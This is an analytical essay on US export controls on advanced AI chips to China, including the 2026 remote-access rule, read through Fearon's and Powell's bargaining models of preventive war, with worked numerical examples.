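# Chip export controls on China as an attempt to prevent a shift in AI power

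## What the chip controls restrict and how they have changed

Export controls are laws that require companies to get government permission before sending certain goods or technology abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most powerful AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted the chipmaking equipment that their firms sell. In November 2026 the United States extended its rules to Chinese companies that rent large amounts of computing power in other countries.

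The chip controls can be read as what international relations theorists call preventive action, in which a state that expects a rival to gain on it acts early to stop the change instead of bargaining over it. American officials mostly explain the controls as a response to China's military modernisation, while Chinese officials describe them as containment. Any test of these readings has to start with the rules, which are technical and have changed almost every year, not always in the same direction.

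### Compute and the firms that supply it

A modern AI model consists of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly. It repeats this for weeks or months. Almost all of the work is multiplication and addition. Running the finished model takes the same kind of arithmetic for each word it produces. Compute is the usual name for the capacity to do this work. With more compute, a laboratory can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users.

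Ordinary processors are slow at the calculations AI requires. AI chips, most of which descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), do thousands of multiplications at once. A laboratory training a leading model links tens of thousands of these chips or more. A fast chip is of little use if data reach it slowly, so each one sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and fast links connect the chips to each other.

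Few firms can make any of this. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the world's AI chips but has no factory that can make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the chips for Nvidia and its American rival AMD. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. Most of the other machines in an advanced chip factory come from three American firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and from Japan's Tokyo Electron.

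These positions took decades to build. ASML worked on extreme ultraviolet machines for about twenty years before factories used them for mass production, so a buyer it turns away cannot get the same machine elsewhere. All of these firms are based in the United States or in places that rely on it for their security, and nearly all use American technology at some point, so a handful of governments can cut off the supply. China has its own firms at several of these stages, including Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI chips, and SMIC, which manufactures them, but they work without the most advanced foreign machines.

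### The legal instruments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American rules. It keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a code (3A090 for advanced AI chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them), and a seller needs a licence to ship a listed item to a restricted destination. BIS also announces how it will judge licence applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all of them, while under "case-by-case" review it weighs each one. The US government can therefore change its policy considerably without altering the list of goods.

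Whether an export needs a licence can depend on the destination country, the buyer, or how the buyer will use the goods. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. The most important here is Country Group D:5, the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a public list of foreign organisations to which nobody may send specified American goods without a licence.

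The reach of a listing has been a matter of negotiation. According to *BIS Export Controls* (2026), a review by the Washington law firm Miller & Chevalier, BIS issued an "Affiliates Rule" in 2025 that extended restrictions on listed firms to companies they own. Less than two months later, during trade talks with China, it suspended the rule until 10 November 2026. BIS can also act less publicly by writing to individual manufacturers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026), a Washington research institute, described such letters in April 2026 about supplies to the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong, which was under no trade sanctions at the time.

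These controls apply to a Taiwanese factory selling a Taiwanese-made chip only because of the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, BIS claims authority over goods made entirely outside the United States if they are the direct product of American technology, software or equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a lawyer's explanation of the rule, gives the extreme case of an item that has no American parts and never enters the United States, but was made on a machine of American design. Since every advanced chip factory uses such machines, the rule covers practically every advanced chip in the world.

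The thresholds themselves rest on a measure that BIS calls total processing performance, or TPP. The technical notes to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) give the method of calculation. In outline:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bits per number)

A multiply-accumulate operation is one multiplication followed by one addition. The factor of 2 counts the two steps separately, as chipmakers do in their specifications, and the last term accounts for precision, since multiplying 16-bit numbers takes more work than multiplying 8-bit ones. Nvidia's H100, the chip behind much of the AI boom of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers by Nvidia's count, which already includes the factor of 2. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The TPP is the same for 16-bit numbers, because the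 chip does half as many operations per second on them.

TPP measures only a chip's calculating capacity. The H200, a later version of the H100 with more and faster memory, has the same TPP but runs large models considerably faster.

### From Huawei to the AI Diffusion Rule

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates the tightening of chip controls from 2018. The first large step came in May 2019, when the Commerce Department put Huawei, then the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, on the Entity List. TSMC could still make the chips Huawei designed, because those chips shipped from Taiwan. In May 2020, and more broadly that August, the department extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei with American tools, and TSMC stopped supplying the company.

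On 7 October 2022 BIS applied the same method to China as a whole. The new rule required licences for AI chips above a performance threshold and for the machines, parts and software that a Chinese factory would need to make advanced chips. It also required "U.S. persons" (American citizens, residents and companies) to get a licence before supporting the development or production of certain chips in China (BIS, 2022). A temporary general licence let some manufacturing in China continue if the goods were for use outside the country.

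Under the 2022 rules, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded thresholds for both calculation speed and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the restricted A100 and H100 but had slower connections.

BIS closed that gap a year later. In October 2023 it dropped the test of connection speed and set the thresholds that still define a restricted chip. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) gives the figures. A chip falls in the upper tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" is at least 5.92. Performance density is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test is meant to prevent buyers from combining many small chips, each under the limit,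 into the equivalent of one large one. The lower tier covers chips with a density below 5.92 that have either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

The A800 and H800 exceeded the new limits. Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just below the thresholds for the lower tier.

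The same package widened the controls in two ways. BIS required licences for shipments to some forty countries besides China, to stop resale through third parties. It also required them for shipments anywhere in the world "for an entity" that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China or another D:5 country. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence, just as its parent in Shenzhen did.

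Controls on chipmaking equipment developed separately, because much of it is not American. Under an informal arrangement with Washington, Japan began in July 2023 to require export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government did the same from September 2023 for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, which use older technology than extreme ultraviolet machines but can still print quite fine circuits. It had withheld permission to send extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019. Neither government named China in its rules. That October, BIS widened its own equipment list in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (Mondaq, 2023) describes the change as an apparent attempt to match the Japanese and Dutch restrictions.

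On 2 December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), added 140 organisations to the Entity List and expanded the foreign direct product rule to cover foreign-made equipment containing any American chip. For certain Chinese factories this covered almost every kind of chipmaking machine, though BIS exempted exports from countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. BIS announced the changes in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024).

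In its last week, the Biden administration issued two more rules. One, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), required contract chipmakers such as TSMC to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip unless, for instance, BIS had approved its designer or a trusted packaging firm attested to the finished chip's capabilities.

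The other was the AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious of the series. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country and sorted countries into tiers. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* lists the main parts: easy access for 18 favoured countries, limits on the number of chips for most others, and special authorisations for data centre operators who met security conditions. The rule also covered the weights (the trained numbers) of the most advanced closed models, which no earlier chip rule had controlled.

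Companies were to comply with the Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would repeal it. The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for the next year and a half. The older controls stayed in force. With the announcement, BIS warned that supplying computing services to train models for companies headquartered in China could, in some circumstances, count as a sign of a forbidden weapons or military-intelligence use.

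### The H20, the H200 and the licences of 2026

The US government reversed its policy on direct chip sales to China twice in 2025. In April the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, which halted sales of the chip. In July it said it would grant those licences, and in August President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

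The second and larger change came on 8 December 2025, when Trump said that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was not cut down for export, and its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold and more than six times that of the H20. BIS kept the threshold but changed how it reviewed license applications. Its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Until then, applications had faced a presumption of denial, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed barred.

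The rule, in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January, attaches conditions to each licence:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia sold a million H200s at home, it could send China at most half a million.
- The exports must not reduce the manufacturing capacity available for American customers.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and military end users remain excluded.
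- An independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment before it leaves.

Because of the last condition, chips bound for China incur a 25% tariff. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so they first enter the United States for testing, and the tariff applies on entry. The administration imposed this tariff on a narrow class of advanced AI chips under a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. Press reports often call the charge a 25% cut of the sales revenue, but legally it is an import duty.

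The number of chips approved and the number delivered then differed widely. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licence records showing that BIS had approved 879,000 H200 and MI325X chips for Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) lists the largest named recipients as Tencent (150,000), Alibaba (75,000) and Baidu (43,000), with another 4,000 chips for the carmaker BYD. Those four account for 31% of the total. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba had asked for about 950,000, while the other three were approved for all they requested. The committee stressed that all four are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged military ties. According to Business Today, only Tencent was on the list at the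 time of the approvals, because the Pentagon had added the other three in February, withdrawn them and listed them again in June.

The records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In May 2026 Reuters found that no H200 had yet arrived under these licences, and in July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. More chips shipped in the autumn. Financial Express (2026) reports that Nvidia booked $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter to 25 October from its licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200. It also cites Reuters reporting that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and that some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

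These numbers are hard to reconcile. If the 600,000 chips accounted for all of the $2.4 billion, each would have sold for $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's price. The previous quarter's sales were smaller still, at under 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. Nvidia's reported sales of licensed chips therefore cannot include most of the Hong Kong stock. Either the count is too high or many of the chips reached Hong Kong some other way. The number of chips delivered inside mainland China is uncertain, but the public evidence points to tens of thousands rather than hundreds of thousands.

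On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors, without giving a reason, that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast.

### The rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a leading Nvidia chip could often still rent one. The chip was in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia or Singapore, and the company used it over the network. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in these years into the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on publication three days later.

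Its main provision covers how data centres use their chips after delivery. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller needs a licence to ship restricted AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. BIS reviews applications case by case. The provision does not restrict rentals to Chinese customers below the 12 million TPP threshold.

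The limit of 12,000,000 TPP allows up to 757 H100s, each with a TPP of 15,832, or the same number of H200s, which have the same TPP. Most press accounts, including that of The Vanguard USA (2026), give a figure of 750, which comes from rounding each chip's TPP up to 16,000. For Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is 333 chips. Clusters of this size are small compared with those on which laboratories train leading models.

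Several features make the limit harder to evade than a cap per building. Sites that share workloads over a network count together as "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the control also covers later changes of use. An operator that bought chips for local customers needs a licence before renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese customers, even if it had no part in the original export. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) cites BIS's explanation that the rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that uses the capacity to train models for a Chinese company. Sellers must obtain information on how the data centre checks its customers' ownership, and if the operator will not supply it, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use.

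The text does not settle whether the limit applies to the capacity a data centre offers each company from a restricted country or all such companies together, and summaries of it differ. The choice matters a great deal for an operator with a dozen small Chinese clients. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up capacity as key issues for firms to raise in their comments to BIS.

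The rule exempts capacity used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos for users, if the operator files a report. Data centres that already served restricted customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

A second provision adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where any shipment of restricted AI chips needs a licence, whoever the customer is. BIS says it added them because the risk of diversion is higher there. When it reviews applications, it will consider how well each country enforces its own export rules and cooperates with American investigators. Governments that tolerate evasion may face consequences including import restrictions and a lower export control status, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

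Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this country requirement, as long as the exporter files a monthly report listing the parties, chip model, quantity, TPP and final destination. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for one. The exemption does not cover the 12 million TPP limit, so the first provision still applies if the American company's Malaysian site rents more than that to Chinese customers.

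Holland & Knight lists a sixth destination, the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among preapproved parties. Other law firms name only the five. They may differ because the Emirates already belonged to the groups of countries that needed licences, and BIS had eased the requirements for them in July 2026.

A third part tightens the duties of contract chipmakers. It gives factories and packaging firms fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not a restricted AI chip when its designer has ties to China, certain other countries or the five newly added ones. Such designers will generally need BIS's approval, which makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made at TSMC. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights, but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

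How much of this is new is disputed. BIS maintains that the phrase "for an entity" in its 2023 rule already covered a data centre abroad if a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of the computing power remotely, and it advises anyone who broke that requirement to come forward. But BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and it had supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it such authority. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's position contestable. If BIS is right, the older rule is stricter than the new one in that it has no minimum size, so a centre with 200 H100s would need a licence if a single Chinese client used most of them.

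### What is in force in early December 2026

The October 2023 thresholds still determine which chips are restricted, and the presumption of denial still applies to sales of the newest ones to China. The controls on equipment and memory also remain, as do the Dutch and Japanese licence requirements. Chinese buyers can legally purchase the H200 under the January conditions, but Nvidia has stopped sending it. The November rule now binds data centres and exporters, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (3 December 2026) describes it as the current regime.

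It is an interim final rule, so it takes effect at once, but BIS may revise it after public comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Shipments already in transit when the rule appeared may still arrive under the old terms until 21 December 2026, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

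## Why an expected power shift can prevent a bargain, and when denial costs less than war

The United States could in principle have kept selling China the best chips in exchange for a concession, such as a promise about how China would use its added strength. Interpreting the controls as an attempt to prevent a power shift assumes that no such promise would be believable. Political scientists who study war have worked out fairly precisely when that is true, and when withholding a source of strength is better than fighting.

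### Why states fight when war wastes the prize

War destroys part of whatever is at stake, so two states that can foresee roughly how a war would end should both prefer to divide the stakes accordingly without fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) made their failure to do so the central puzzle of the subject. Suppose a state has a 70% chance of winning a disputed territory, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 of the territory to that state and 0.2 to its opponent, which has a 30% chance of winning. Any split that gives the stronger state between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both better off than fighting would. An explanation of war between rational governments therefore has to show why they fail to agree on such a split. The lack of a world government to stop states from attacking each other, or the faster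 growth of one state, is not enough to explain this.

Fearon found two convincing reasons why governments may fight even when a deal exists that both would prefer to war. The first is that they may disagree about their odds of winning, because each knows things about its own forces that the other does not and has a motive to mislead. In 1904 Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side's chances were about even. Japan could not correct the Russians without weakening its own plan of attack. The second is a commitment problem, in which both governments know everything that matters, but at least one will later have reason to break the deal. Fearon also allowed that some prizes might be impossible to divide. Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that this is a commitment problem too, because the two states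 could draw lots at the same odds as a war and avoid its deaths and expense, if each could trust the other to accept losing.

Better information can settle a disagreement about strength or motives, but it can't solve a commitment problem. In Fearon's model of preventive war, states that understand each other perfectly can still go to war. Explanations of the chip controls divide along the same line. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis, attributes American policy in part to the difficulty of telling civilian from military use in an economy where the state, private firms and the armed forces are closely linked. On that account, China could remove some of the motive for the controls by proving that its chips stay in civilian hands. If the motive is a commitment problem, that proof would help much less, because China would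 still be stronger later.

### The promise a rising state cannot keep

A declining state can offer not to attack while it still has the advantage. The rising state has good reason to accept, and in return it can make concessions now and promise moderation later. But the agreement has to last for years while the rising state keeps growing, and at some point that state can get more by threatening war than the agreement gives it. No court or police force can make it keep its promise. The declining state foresees this and discounts the promise from the start.

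Fearon concluded from this that, contrary to the usual picture of preventive war, a declining state may fight because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack one day. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, but it would have controlled enough oil to have great leverage over a country that relied on oil. The argument doesn't depend on bad intentions either, because oil prices could be expected to rise with fewer competing sellers, whatever Saddam Hussein had in mind.

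German leaders in 1914 were willing to run a serious risk of a general war partly because they feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, where its policy threatened the stability of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Fearon thought such a promise too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing, because once Russia was stronger, it could push harder and Austria would have to give way.

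He did not claim that this logic produced the war by itself, and scholars disagree about how much it explains in general. The historian A.J.P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The political scientist Jack Levy was more cautious in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), arguing, as Fearon reports, that preventive considerations are rarely enough to cause a war on their own. In a later article, Levy defined preventive war as a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power, and recommended treating prevention as a motive that can contribute to a war, not as a type of war. An export ban is not a preventive war under that definition, though the same motive may lie behind it.

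### A worked example

In a simplified version of the model that Fearon and Powell use, two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. The declining state's chance of winning a war is p, and the winner takes the whole prize from then on. War costs each side c, spread over all periods. Each period counts δ (delta) times as much as the one before it. With δ = 0.9, the current period has a tenth of the total weight, and all later periods together have the rest. All payoffs below are per-period averages calculated with these weights.

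The declining state compares two things:

War now = p(now) − c

Best possible deal = (1 − δ) + δ × (p(next) + c)

The first part of the deal is the current period. The rising state can hand over the entire prize, which is worth 1, but no more than that. The second part is everything afterwards. From the next period on, the rising state can secure 1 − p(next) − c by fighting, so it will never settle for less, and that leaves at most p(next) + c for the declining state. Bargaining must therefore fail if:

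p(now) − c > 1 − δ + δ(p(next) + c)

Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9, war costs each state c = 0.1 of the prize, and the declining state's chance of winning, p, is now 0.7. War is worth 0.60 a period to the declining state and 0.20 to the rising one, so both would prefer a permanent 70/30 split. But if p will fall to 0.4 in the next period and stay there, the rising state could then get 0.50 by fighting and would no longer accept 0.30. The most it can credibly offer is the whole prize now and half of it afterwards, which is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 a period. That is less than 0.60, so the declining state fights, and the two states together lose a fifth of the prize.

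If p falls only to 0.5, the best deal is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, and a bargain is possible. A bargain remains possible as long as p falls no lower than about 0.46.

Powell's version of the condition is more general and perhaps more intuitive. He compared the growth in what the rising state can secure by force with the bargaining surplus, meaning the value that peace saves. In the example, the surplus is 0.20. The amount that the rising state can secure by force grows from 0.20 to 0.50, or 0.45 after discounting. This increase of 0.25 is larger than the surplus, so no division works. If the states are very patient, bargaining fails when p drops in one step by more than the two sides' combined cost of war. Powell showed that the same condition explains breakdowns in models of coups and long civil wars, wherever the parties divide benefits over time, cannot commit to future divisions,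 and can use force to lock in a share at some cost.

The obstacle is partly timing, because the rising state will be rich later but cannot pay enough now. In the example, it falls short by only half of one period's prize. If it could borrow against its future gains and pay the declining state at once, a deal would be possible. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) reports a similar result from Krainin and co-authors (2022), that opening capital markets to rival states can resolve the commitment problem.

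The speed of a power shift matters as much as its size. Suppose that p falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and then, one period later, to 0.4. Taken alone, each fall leaves room for a bargain, because the best deal is worth more than war. At the first fall the deal appears to be worth 0.64 and war 0.60, and at the second the deal is worth 0.55 and war 0.40. But the 0.64 assumes that p stays at 0.5. A declining state that foresees the second fall can expect at best the whole prize for two periods and half of it afterwards, which is worth 0.595, slightly less than war.

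| Path of p, by period | War now | Best possible deal | Can they bargain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, then 0.4 for good | 0.60 | 0.55 | No |
| 0.7, then 0.5 for good | 0.60 | 0.64 | Yes |
| 0.7, 0.5, then 0.4 for good | 0.60 | 0.595 | No |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.5, then 0.4 for good | 0.60 | 0.64 | Yes |

So failing the test proves that no bargain can hold, but passing it does not guarantee peace. The power shift in the last row is the same size as in the first, but a two-period delay is enough to make a deal possible.

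Caution is also needed because the "best possible deal" gives the declining state everything saved by avoiding war. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes the offers, and once it is stronger it offers only just enough to prevent a war. After a fall to 0.5, the declining state would get 0.4 a period instead of 0.6, making the whole deal worth 0.46. War would then be the better choice for the declining state, even though under the test a bargain is possible. Under these rules, p cannot fall below about 0.66 without a war. Whether a modest power shift is dangerous or harmless therefore depends on which state has the bargaining advantage in later negotiations, which the theory does not settle.

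### When denial costs less than war

Denial keeps p(next) from falling. If the declining state can withhold something its rival needs, and so hold its own chance of winning at 0.5 instead of letting it fall to 0.4, the best deal it can get rises from 0.55 to 0.64. War is still worth 0.60, so denial is better than war as long as lost sales, enforcement and retaliation cost the declining state less than 0.04 a period.

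If denial costs between 0.04 and 0.09, it is worse than war but better than letting the shift happen. A government that would never start a war would therefore accept a higher cost for denial than one seriously considering war. The 0.04 limit is generous because it again assumes the best possible deal. If the rising state makes the offers, even controls that cost nothing and held p at 0.5 would not be enough.

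In *Sanctions and Preventive War*, McCormack and Pascoe (2017) use a model to argue that a state can use sanctions to smooth a power shift that would otherwise lead to preventive war. *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, Peace Science Digest's summary for general readers, describes the model's main assumptions. Sanctions reduce consumption in both the sanctioning state and its target, and they shift military power towards the sanctioning state. Each side then chooses between fighting and accepting the other's terms.

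In the model, only moderate sanctions make war much less likely. Weak sanctions barely change the power shift, so the declining state still has a reason to attack. Very harsh ones can push the target to arm quickly or to strike before they take effect. The severity of a sanction depends on how much each country relies on the other's trade, so the same embargo could be too weak against one target and too harsh against another.

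The same logic makes harsh sanctions dangerous. A target that expects sanctions to reduce its future strength becomes a declining state with its own motive for preventive war, and China could conceivably be in that position. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that the models of Fearon and Powell predict that rising states will keep the peace and wait. But Germany and Japan, which they count as weak but rising, went to war in the Second World War.

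One of McCormack and Pascoe's two historical cases is American sanctions on Iran during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. Iran had bought its weapons from the West and could not get proper spare parts. By the end of the war, according to Peace Science Digest, only 12 of its 500 helicopters still worked, and it had received 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered. This is good evidence that denial can wear down an army that depends on foreign equipment, although the long war also used up equipment far faster than peacetime would have. It is much weaker evidence that sanctions took the place of a war, because that would be true only if the United States would otherwise have attacked Iran to stop its rise.

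McCormack and Pascoe also argue that sanctions should be judged against what would have happened without them, not against the situation before them. A declining state may lose ground under sanctions and still do better than it would have otherwise. This logic is correct, and it means that a target growing stronger doesn't by itself show that sanctions failed. But it also makes failure hard to recognise, because anyone defending a policy of denial can say that things would have been worse without it. Testing that claim requires an independent estimate of how fast the target would have grown without sanctions.

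Denial may also lower c, because war destroys trade and countries that trade less have less to lose by fighting. In *Can sanctions deter wars?*, Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026) estimated this effect for Russia and Ukraine with a model that combines trade and diplomacy. They found that when Ukraine moved its trade away from Russia after the 2014 annexation of Crimea, this reduced Ukraine's economic exposure to a war but made war more likely.

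The same thing can happen in the worked example. Suppose that controls hold p at 0.5 but cut so much trade that each side's cost of war drops from 0.10 to 0.07. War is now worth 0.63 to the declining state and the best deal only 0.61, so the bargain fails even though the controls have preserved that state's strength. This happens once each side's cost of war falls below about 0.08. A state that wants denial to replace war therefore has a reason to keep denial narrow and continue trading in everything else.

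Denial may not be an alternative to conflict. In Liu and Wen's model, the "war" that a declining state starts may be an embargo, sanctions or prohibitive tariffs. The rising state can maintain trade barriers, which shrink the market the two states are competing over and so make it less worth fighting for. The result is an "inefficient peace", poorer than free trade but better than a trade war. Liu and Wen contrast their model with a 2021 model by Schram, in which a declining state starts low-level conflicts to slow its rival's rise. Schram's model is closer to denial, because Liu and Wen's barriers don't affect the power shift. An export ban can therefore be a war in Liu and Wen's model and a less damaging substitute for war in Schram's.

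### Bargaining over the sources of power

A declining state could negotiate over its rival's rise instead of blocking it. Fearon noted that the rising state can benefit from limiting its own strength. In the worked example, it gets only 0.20 if the declining state attacks. If it could stop the shift at 0.5 and give the declining state just enough to prevent war, it would get 0.40. European diplomats in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had a similar practice they called compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains.

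Giving up a source of power makes a state's next negotiation harder. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Concessions of this sort may lead to further demands, and eventually to war.

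Fearon showed in a 1996 paper that this is not quite right. In his model, which Powell restates, two states bargain over territory, and each state's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it holds. If small transfers of territory cause only small changes in military strength, the states never fight. One state gains territory step by step, and the other is just willing to accept each step because the next loss is never large enough to justify a war.

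War can break out when gaining a piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, would make a state suddenly stronger. Powell found that how large this jump in strength must be depends on which state makes the offers. If the gaining state makes them, any jump can be enough. If the state giving ground makes them, and war would destroy a fraction d of the prize, the gaining state's chance of winning must jump by at least d/(1 − d). For example, if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the jump must be at least 0.25.

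This result implies that a declining state can trade away, a little at a time, something that strengthens its rival gradually. It has much better reason to refuse outright if the thing could cause a jump in the rival's strength. Thomas Chadefaux's *Bargaining over Power* (2011) extends the idea with a model in which states negotiate over power itself, and examines why a rising state would not simply lower its expected strength to reassure its rival.

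One difficulty with bargaining over the sources of power is that the limit has to last. A state that promises to own fewer advanced chips can later buy or build more, in secret or openly once it feels strong enough, whereas a state that hands over a mountain pass has to fight to get it back. Such a bargain requires the state to commit to the limit instead of committing not to use its future strength. This helps only if a breach of the limit is easier to detect or slower to carry out than a breach of a promise not to use that strength.

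### Assumptions that suit nuclear powers badly

The model's assumptions that matter most for the United States and China are that both sides know p, that war is a usable alternative to a bargain, that the power shift is sudden, and that the winner takes everything.

No government knows how AI will change its chance of winning a war. This uncertainty weakens the case for prevention, by an amount that depends on who makes the offers. Suppose p may fall from 0.7 to 0.4 but may also stay where it is. If the declining state can expect the deals most favourable to it, it should fight only if it thinks the fall is more than about 81% likely. If the rising state makes the offers in later periods, the figure is about 15%. Governments may also disagree about p because each has private information. Powell expected most real cases to involve both private information and a commitment problem, and acknowledged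 that this makes a commitment problem hard to identify from the record.

War is an even poorer fit, because c is enormous between two countries that can destroy each other's cities, and it is unclear what "winning" would mean. The model can handle a high cost, but with δ = 0.9, once war costs each side more than about 0.47 of the prize, no power shift makes bargaining impossible, not even a fall from certain victory to certain defeat. If war costs more than the whole prize, it has a negative payoff for both sides, whoever makes the offers. The model therefore mostly predicts that nuclear powers will not fight a preventive war.

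Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower raised the possibility of preventive war with his secretary of state, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower thought that the United States could deter an attack, but he worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely would drive the country either to war or to some form of dictatorship. If so, he wrote, it would have to consider whether to start a war at the best moment it could choose. He was concerned about the endless expense of keeping up rather than a sudden power shift. Powell models this problem separately, showing that a state may fight when the cost of defending the status quo in every future period exceeds the cost of a war. The same comparison applies to denial, which also has a cost in every period and may become more expensive as the target finds substitutes.

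The assumption of a sudden shift is harder to assess. Compute accumulates over years, which suggests that p would change in many small steps, with room to bargain at each. Some writers expect a jump instead. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two mechanisms to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and claims that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of war shortly before one state reaches it. If that is right, we should expect bargains over chips to fail. But the argument assumes that the advantage would arrive quickly and that it would decide a conflict between nuclear powers, and neither is known.

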